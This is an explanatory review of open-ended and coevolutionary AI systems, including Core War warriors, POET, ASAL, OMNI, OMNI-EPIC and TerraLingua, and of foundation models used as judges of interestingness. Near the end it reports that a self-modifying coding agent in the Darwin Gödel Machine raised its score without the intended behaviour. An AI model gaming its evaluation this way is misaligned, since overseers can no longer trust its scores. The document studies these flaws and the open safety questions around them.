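When organisms compete, each is part of the problem the other has to solve. *Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) uses such competition to evolve programs for Core War, a game from 1984. The programs, called warriors, share a circular memory, typically of 8,000 cells, and try to make one another crash. A warrior can overwrite an opponent's code, copy itself elsewhere or search for enemies before attacking. The name comes from the Red Queen hypothesis in biology, that species must keep evolving just to keep up with their rivals.

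The system starts with one warrior. In each round, it evolves a new warrior to beat all the earlier ones in a shared battle, then adds the winner to the list of opponents, which stay fixed. A large language model, GPT-4.1 mini, writes new warriors and modifies existing ones. Within each round, MAP-Elites keeps the best warrior for each combination of memory use and number of processes started. Without this protection for diversity, the search found weaker warriors.

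A battle with *N* warriors awards *N* points in total, spread evenly over time and shared among the warriors still running. If one of two warriors crashes halfway through, it gets 0.5 points and the survivor gets 1.5. If both survive to the end, each gets 1 point.

Kumar and colleagues measured generality as the fraction of 317 unseen human-written warriors that a program defeats or ties one-on-one. The measure is useful because these opponents play no part in selection. But it also gives a warrior credit for only surviving alongside its opponent, so reporting wins separately would help.

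A single round against a fixed opponent mostly produced specialists. Kumar and colleagues evolved one warrior against each of 294 human-written programs. For 96.3% of those programs, at least one evolved warrior could win or tie, but the average evolved warrior could do so against only 27.9%. With more rounds and a changing set of opponents, the warriors became more general on average. One evolved warrior defeated about 80% of the human-written programs.

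Across 96 runs with different starting warriors, the programs became more alike in behaviour but not in code. Kumar and colleagues compare this to convergent evolution, as when insects and mammals evolved eyes independently. The trend was weak and appeared only when they combined many runs. If the trend follows the logarithmic curve they fitted, full convergence would take exponentially many rounds.

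"Behaviour" here means a warrior's list of scores against the human-written programs, so two warriors that beat every opponent equally quickly would count as identical even if they used different methods. The result therefore shows convergence in performance, and possibly in strategy. Either way, the system did not keep producing the new ways to win that a builder would hope for from open-ended evolution.

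### Cycling

A player can beat its current opponent without improving. *Coevolutionary Dynamics in a Minimal Substrate* (Watson, 2001) uses simple number games to show how coevolving players can keep returning to earlier strategies. In one such game, each player is a pair of numbers. Two players compare their numbers in the position where they are closest, and the player with the larger number wins.

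| Challenger | Champion | Closest position | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 9) | (6, 7) | second | (1, 9) |
| (3, 5) | (1, 9) | first | (3, 5) |
| (6, 7) | (3, 5) | second | (6, 7) |

Each challenger beats the current champion, but the third challenger is the original champion. The champions' totals go from 13 to 10 to 8 and back to 13, so if the aim was a high total, the three wins produced no net gain. A record of wins against current opponents would hide this, because it would show only successes.

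The usual way to reduce cycling is to keep old opponents. Kumar and colleagues counted sets of three warriors in which each beat one of the others, as in rock–paper–scissors. Such sets were 77% less common when warriors faced up to ten previous champions instead of only the latest one.

But a longer history also weakens the pressure to change. By the tenth round, the newest champion is only one of ten opponents. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that the task therefore changes less with each round. Keeping a varied sample of old opponents instead of all of them would limit the slowdown but might let some cycles return.

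### When one side gets too far ahead

If one population wins every contest, all its members score the same and all its opponents score zero. Selection then has no fitness differences to act on in either population, so both drift. Researchers call this disengagement.

One remedy is to reward the stronger side for winning often, but not every time. *Caring versus Sharing* compared this with resource sharing in a simple matching game and found that the two work differently. Holding the stronger side back prevented disengagement and could make the populations less likely to get stuck at a mediocre level. In *Substitution of the Fittest*, Alcaraz-Herrera and Cartlidge (2021) proposed another remedy for two competing populations and designed it to need no tuning.

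POET deals with the problem by discarding terrains on which walkers score below 50. This works because a walker can score partial points. In the game that Dharna and colleagues used, points are rarer, and a level may be impossible, for example because walls surround the key. Their system therefore rejects a level if a program that plans ahead cannot beat it, or if a program that plays at random can. However, the system also rejects solvable levels that are too hard for the planning program, which limits how difficult the levels can become.

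### Settling for easy problems

POET has some protection against collusion. It rejects terrains that are too easy and favours novel ones, so it cannot fill up with copies of flat ground. But a terrain can reproduce only once its walker scores 200, so terrains that are quick to learn can start reproducing earlier. The novelty ranking has to counteract this advantage.

Collusion is harder to avoid when populations succeed only by working together. *Novelty Driven Cooperative Coevolution* describes how such populations tend to settle into stable partnerships that are far from the best available. If two robots have adapted to each other's poor technique, improving only one may make the pair do worse. The paper uses novelty search to get populations out of these partnerships, but someone must again choose how to describe behaviour.

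### The ceiling set by the space of problems

Coevolution can explore only the problems that its designer's encoding can represent. Stanley acknowledged in his workshop talk that mazes can become more varied but will always be mazes. The original POET was limited further because its stumps and gaps had maximum sizes. Enhanced POET's landscapes had no such limits, and ANNECS kept rising for much longer.

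Wang and colleagues still expect the count to level off eventually, because their walker can physically cross only so many obstacle courses. They argue that the algorithm has no such limit and would continue in a richer world. That is plausible, but a richer world also contains more impossible and pointless problems, so the algorithm would need a better way to choose among them. OMNI, a later system, uses a language model to make that choice.

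POET's solvers are also limited. Its optimization changes only the connection strengths in a network of fixed size, so a walker can learn to jump but can never gain a sensor or a joint. POET therefore offers less scope for new machinery than Avida.

Wang and colleagues suggest evolving the body along with the terrain and the network. That would raise the limit on what can evolve, but it would also bring back some old loopholes. The textbook chapter *Open-ended Neuroevolution* describes an optimizer that could redesign a similar walker without any limits on its body. It produced a very tall robot that "solved" the course by falling over and landing near the exit, much as Sims's creatures had done in the 1990s.

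## Using a trained model as the judge of what is interesting

A robot in a simulated kitchen could spend forever learning to lay out the cutlery in slightly different ways. Each arrangement would be new and learnable, but few people would find the tenth interesting. Nobody has found a formula that matches this judgement, so several research groups use foundation models to make it. People mostly write about and photograph things that interest them, so a model trained on enough human text and images may have learned some of what people find interesting.

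### Comparing a world with its own past

*Automating the Search for Artificial Life with Foundation Models* (Kumar, Lu and colleagues, 2024) introduced ASAL, which searches for the rules and starting states of simulated worlds. ASAL mainly uses CLIP, a pair of neural networks trained on images from the internet and their captions. One network turns an image into a vector (a long list of numbers), and the other does the same for text. Training brings the vectors of matching images and captions closer together, so the vector for a photo of a caterpillar should end up near the vector for the words "a caterpillar".

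ASAL runs a world, draws its state as an image at chosen times, and passes each image to CLIP. It then measures how similar the vectors are, where 1 means that two vectors point in the same direction. The program can use these similarities for three kinds of search:

- A target search looks for a world whose images match a written prompt, or a series of prompts at different times.
- An open-endedness search looks for a world whose images keep differing from its own earlier ones.
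- An illumination search looks for a set of worlds that differ from one another as much as possible.

If *z*<sub>*T*</sub> is the vector of the image at time *T*, the novelty of that image is

1 − (the highest similarity between *z*<sub>*T*</sub> and any earlier vector)

and the open-endedness score is the average over the run. Suppose a world alternates between two pictures whose similarity is 0.8. The second image scores 0.2 and all later ones score zero, so the average soon approaches zero. A world that keeps producing pictures with a similarity of 0.8 to their closest predecessor would score 0.2 however long it ran. This is much like novelty search with an archive of the world's own past, except that CLIP's vector replaces the designer's description of behaviour.

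### What ASAL found

| World | Kind of search | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Life-like automata | Open-endedness | The Game of Life ranked in the top 5% of rules |
| Lenia | Target, illumination | New patterns, many resembling microscope images of cells and bacteria |
| Boids (bird-like objects that steer by their neighbours) | Target, illumination | Flocking, snaking, circling and grouping |
| Particle Life | Target, illumination | Among others, a "caterpillar", which needed at least 1,000 particles |
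| Neural cellular automata (a neural network updates each cell) | Series of targets | For "one cell" then "two cells", a rule that makes a cell divide |

Kumar and colleagues tried the open-endedness search only on the Life-like automata, where they could test every rule. They ran each rule for 2,048 steps from 256 random starting states and sampled 32 time steps for the score. The highest-scoring rules neither settled nor exploded. The Game of Life ranked in the top 5%, which is reassuring because people had singled it out long before CLIP existed. But the top 5% contains about 13,000 rules, so this isn't a demanding test.

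The ASAL paper left Lenia and Boids out of its search for sustained novelty because early experiments suggested that novelty was hard to sustain there. It also left out neural cellular automata, on the suspicion that they were so flexible that the search might find no meaningful structure. ASAL's results in Lenia and Boids are therefore evidence that it can find varied worlds, but not that any of those worlds keeps changing.

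Using an image model mattered more than which one was used. In the illumination searches, Kumar and colleagues judged CLIP's results slightly more varied than DINOv2's, and both clearly better than the results of comparing raw pixels. Two frames of random static look the same to a person but differ in a large share of their pixels, so a pixel comparison rates them as very different.

CLIP can also help a builder decide when to stop a run. In one Lenia world, the CLIP vector stopped changing much when the world looked static.

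### Letting a second model choose the targets

In ASAL's target search, a person still has to write the prompts. *Guiding Evolution of Artificial Life Using Vision-Language Models* (Baid, Erlebach and colleagues, 2025) gave this job to a second model, Gemma-3, which receives a video of the current world and proposes the next target. The world has to match only the newest prompt in one version, EST, and the whole series so far in the other, ETT.

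They tested both in Lenia with nine starting prompts, including "a pepperoni pizza" and "a microbe", running eight rounds for each. Between the first round and the last, the open-endedness score rose by an average of 0.009 ± 0.004 with EST and 0.002 ± 0.004 with ETT. The EST increase is small, and the ETT increase could easily be chance. The scores averaged about 0.05, so a typical image had a similarity of about 0.95 to an earlier one.

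ETT produced more coherent sequences but sometimes got stuck. After starting from "a flower", Gemma-3 used the word "fragment" in each of the last four prompts. As the list grew, each new prompt also had less influence on the search. Some patterns vanished and never came back. Flow-Lenia conserves mass, which would have prevented this, but Baid and colleagues saw no interesting behaviour when they briefly tried it.

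An image model can also supplement a hand-written measure. Berdica and colleagues added DINOv2 to the score for their Petri dishes because their statistics on territory ignored shape, spatial arrangement and colour.

### Choosing tasks worth learning

*OMNI* (Zhang, Lehman and colleagues, 2023) uses a language model to help choose tasks for a learning agent. It starts from learning progress, which is how fast the agent's success rate on a task is changing. Tasks that are far too hard or already mastered show no progress, but a boring task like "collect seven wood" can show as much as "make a pickaxe". OMNI therefore tells a language model what the agent can already do and asks which other tasks are interesting. OMNI then multiplies the chance of training on a task judged boring by 0.001.

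Their version of Crafter, a two-dimensional game like Minecraft, had 15 interesting tasks, 90 boring ones and 1,023 that the agent always failed. If the agent made equal progress on all 105 learnable tasks, the boring ones would take up 86% of training without the filter and 0.6% with it.

Zhang and colleagues also used BabyAI, a grid of small rooms, and AI2-THOR, a realistic simulated kitchen. The table gives the median number of tasks learned over ten runs:

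| How the program chose tasks | Crafter, all tasks | Crafter, interesting tasks | BabyAI | AI2-THOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| By learning progress | 55 | 9 | 4 | 2 |
| By learning progress and a language model | 82 | 14 | 8 | 13 |

The filter even increased the number of boring tasks learned in Crafter, presumably because an agent that can collect wood well can also collect seven pieces. In Crafter and BabyAI, the language model did almost as well as a filter designed to be ideal.

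The judgements were fairly easy, though. Zhang and colleagues made the boring tasks by adding numbers to the interesting ones, and their prompt asked for "interestingly different" skills and included examples. Recognizing "collect seven wood" as a repeat of "collect wood" requires little sense of what is interesting. The filter also worked when the boring tasks were synonyms or combinations of interesting ones, but those are repeats too. In AI2-THOR, the language model proposed its own tasks, while the other two methods drew on random sequences of up to ten goals, most of which were too hard. The language model's advantage there may come mainly from proposing tasks of suitable difficulty.

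### Writing new tasks as code

OMNI's tasks all took place in worlds that somebody had already built. Faldor, Cully and colleagues (2024), in *OMNI-EPIC*, had a language model write the worlds as well:

1. The model reads descriptions of several similar past tasks, including failures, and proposes a new one.
2. It writes code for the simulated world, the reward, and a test of whether the robot has succeeded.
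3. A second check compares the task with the most similar ones in the archive and discards it if it isn't interestingly new.
4. A robot trains on the task, starting from the skills of a robot that solved a similar one.
5. If the robot fails, the model revises the code and the robot tries again, up to a fixed number of attempts. The archive keeps both solved and failed tasks.

In one run, robots had learned to cross a bridge with gaps and another with moving segments, so the model proposed a bridge with both. A robot learned to cross it. After a robot failed to push a box to a target on a moving platform, later platform tasks involved no pushing. Robots learned 16 tasks in this run and failed at 6, and the second check rejected one.

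Faldor and colleagues compared the full system with a version without an archive and a version without instructions or checks about interestingness. The full system produced a wider variety of tasks, but the comparison used only three runs of each version and assumed that robots could solve every task.

The full system also did best on a stricter version of ANNECS, POET's count of new environments created and solved. The stricter count includes a task only if a language model also rates it as interesting. In five runs of each version of the system with real training, this count was still rising at the end. OMNI-EPIC already discards tasks that fail a similar check, so the stricter count is no more independent of OMNI-EPIC than the original ANNECS was of POET.

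### Novel, but learnable

None of these systems defines "interesting". Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, replace the word with a condition on what an observer can learn. Suppose a system produces a series of artifacts, which could be organisms, obstacle courses or scientific papers. An observer who has seen the first *t* of them predicts a later one, number *T*, and ℓ(*t*, *T*) is the size of the error. The system is open-ended for that observer if it meets two conditions:

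- Novelty: for every *t* and every *T* > *t*, there is a later *T*′ with E[ℓ(*t*, *T*′)] > E[ℓ(*t*, *T*)].
- Learnability: whenever *t* < *t*′ < *T*, E[ℓ(*t*′, *T*)] < E[ℓ(*t*, *T*)].

E stands for the expected value, which averages over chance. Novelty means that an observer who stops studying the system will always meet something harder to predict later on. Learnability means that seeing more of the series makes any given future artifact easier to predict. These errors satisfy both conditions:

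| Artifacts seen so far | Error on artifact 4 | Error on artifact 5 | Error on artifact 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The errors rise along each row, which is novelty, and fall down each column, which is learnability.

A television showing static fails the first condition. Every frame comes from the same random distribution, so frame 10,000 is no harder to predict than frame 10. If someone keeps switching the television to new, unrelated random distributions, the new channels may be surprising, but the system fails the second condition because earlier channels don't help to predict later ones.

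However, the definition doesn't exclude every kind of noise. Imagine a particle on an endless line that takes a random step left or right at each moment. The best forecast of its future position is its current one, and the expected squared error is

σ<sup>2</sup>(*T* − *t*)

where σ<sup>2</sup> is the variance of one step. With σ<sup>2</sup> = 1, this gives exactly the numbers in the table, so aimless drift counts as open-ended for an observer who is predicting position. Neutral mutations that build up in a genome would cause a similar problem. An observer can avoid it by measuring error on something else, because Hughes and colleagues leave it to each observer to decide which features matter. The definition is therefore precise only after somebody has made that choice, and they require observers to make it without knowing the system.

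Whether a system counts as open-ended also depends on the observer's abilities and the timescale. New aircraft designs might be novel and learnable for an engineering student but incomprehensible to a mouse. AdA, an agent trained on a huge range of simulated tasks, stopped producing much novelty after about a month, so Hughes and colleagues call it open-ended over roughly that period. They reject Stepney and Hickinbotham's doubts about quantifying open-endedness and suggest using human ratings, language models or a prediction program that learns during the run, but they report no such test. ASAL's score covers only novelty, because CLIP doesn't learn as a simulation runs.

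### A judge that doesn't intervene

ASAL and OMNI use the model's judgements to determine what happens next. *TerraLingua* (2026), from Cognizant AI Lab and the University of Texas at Austin, uses a model only to analyse the records afterwards.

Its world is a 50 by 50 grid that starts with 20 agents, each controlled by a language model. Agents need food for energy, live for at most 100 steps, and can reproduce, passing on slightly altered personality traits. They can also leave written notes, called artifacts, which other agents can read, edit, carry or destroy. These notes can remain after their authors die. In one case, an agent left path markers that others later used to find their way and gather food.

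Other language models, together called the AI Anthropologist, labelled the agents' behaviour, traced which notes had influenced later ones, and rated each note's novelty from 0 to 5. The researchers measured complexity separately with statistics on vocabulary, grammar, compressibility and predictability. They tested eight conditions with five runs each, of up to 3,000 steps. These are the averages for four of them:

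| Condition | Steps before the run ended | Notes per agent | Share of notes rated highly novel | Complexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard (scarce food, minimal guidance) | 1,671 | 5.31 | 0.21% | 0.68 |
| Agents told to be creative | 108 | 9.62 | 0.19% | 0.73 |
| Plentiful food and longer memory | 419 | 3.70 | 1.06% | 0.63 |
| Agents cannot read notes | 2,251 | 3.29 | 0.12% | 0.60 |

Agents told to be creative wrote the most, but they neglected food and reproduction, and their populations soon died out. When food was plentiful, a larger share of notes was highly novel, but the longest chain of notes building on one another averaged 102, compared with 175 in the standard condition. *TerraLingua* concludes that evidence of open-endedness should include long chains and rising complexity as well as novelty.

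That conclusion is sensible, but the comparison is flawed because runs with plentiful food were only a quarter as long. Their chains actually grew faster, by about one link every 4 steps instead of every 10. Short runs may also score higher on novelty, because early notes have little to repeat. One note written at step 0, "Hello, I'm alive!", received the full 5 points.

### Appearance and function

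The most serious objection to these judges is that they assess how something looks or reads, not what it does. CLIP receives only images. The "caterpillar" in Particle Life resembles a caterpillar, but the search didn't require it to eat, reproduce or inherit anything. Conversely, if a digital organism evolved a better copying routine that didn't change its picture, its score would stay the same.

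A text judge has a similar weakness. It gave 4 points for novelty to a TerraLingua note offering an "Energy Sharing Hub" that agents could activate to transfer 10 units of energy. But notes are only text, and the world has no action for activating them. The note could still have encouraged agents to share energy by the normal means, so a builder would need to check what agents did after reading it.

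Kumar and colleagues reply that researchers can turn most artificial worlds into images, including worlds made of programs, and that video or three-dimensional models could replace CLIP. Such models would reveal more about movement, but a world can still look lively without containing new mechanisms. A direct test of function is better where one exists. For the dividing cell, a builder could check whether both daughters divide again. OMNI-EPIC comes closer to testing function, because a robot has to perform the task in a physics simulator.

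### Familiar taste and hidden reasons

Which patterns a model rates as interesting also depends on its training data. Images resembling Lenia's microscope-like patterns may be common in that data, or CLIP may be good at distinguishing things that resemble the photographs it was trained on. An organism unlike anything in those photographs could get a vector that captures little about it.

Faldor and colleagues admit that OMNI-EPIC might be reproducing environments from its training data. They reply that this would still be useful, that they found no copies online, and that a growing archive of discoveries might lead the model beyond human examples. They have not tested this last hypothesis in long runs. Hughes and colleagues partly want the judge to reflect human taste, because they want systems whose discoveries people can understand and use. That is a good reason to use such a judge for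 engineering, but a weaker one for studying forms of life that people have never imagined.

The judges are also opaque. Nobody can tell from CLIP's numbers why one world scored higher than another, a problem that motivated multi-scale path divergence. Language models can give written reasons, as GPT-4 did when it proposed tasks for OMNI, but a plausible reason may not be what determined the answer. The AI Anthropologist's labels are more useful here because they refer to log entries that a person can check.

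### Gaming the judge

In the OMNI paper, Zhang and colleagues expect any model of interestingness to show flaws once a system optimizes against it. For example, if someone trained a task generator to get high ratings, the ratings might stop reflecting what people find interesting. They propose continually updating the judge with human feedback, which repeats the familiar cycle of patching a fitness function each time a system exploits it.

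Automated tests of success can also be wrong. When Faldor and colleagues asked 50 people to evaluate OMNI-EPIC's robots, their answers matched the program's verdicts 72.7% of the time. Faldor and colleagues argue that the success test is harder to exploit than the reward, because robots don't train on it. But the test also determines which robots become starting points for later ones, so later robots can inherit the behavior of one that passed by mistake.

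*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that started with one coding agent, a program that uses a language model to write software. Agents in a growing archive modified their own code, and the system tested each new version on programming problems. The system was more likely to choose higher-scoring agents as parents, but it could choose any agent in the archive. After 80 rounds, the success rate had risen from 20% to 50% on one set of problems and from 14.2% to 30.7% on another.

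This design assumes that an agent that does better on the problems is better at coding, and so better at improving its own code. The gains partly support that assumption. But Zhang and colleagues also reported that an agent had raised a score without producing the behaviour the score was meant to measure. The archive would not prevent this, since it preserves useful intermediate versions but doesn't check whether their scores reflect the intended behaviour.

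TerraLingua offers better protection because its agents never receive the judge's ratings and the ratings do not affect which agents survive. The judge can still make mistakes, but the agents cannot evolve to exploit them. However, this also means the judge cannot guide the search.

### Goals that are hard to specify

Some researchers see the same difficulty as a safety problem. Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020), in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, ask whether people can predictably control a system built to be creative. *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI* (2025) adds that guidance that works early may stop working as the system changes, so people would have to keep updating it. It also notes that the usual account of aligning AI with human values assumes a fixed objective written by a designer, which an open-ended system doesn't have.

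Hughes and colleagues agree that such systems often lack a clear objective for a designer to correct, and are unpredictable by design. They suggest that people could steer a system by giving feedback on what it produces, and that the system should alert them to unexpected and important results. This works only while people understand those results. Under their definition, a system that people can no longer follow is no longer learnable, and so no longer open-ended, for them, even if it keeps producing new things. They regard steering a system toward a chosen goal without ending its open-endedness as an unsolved problem.
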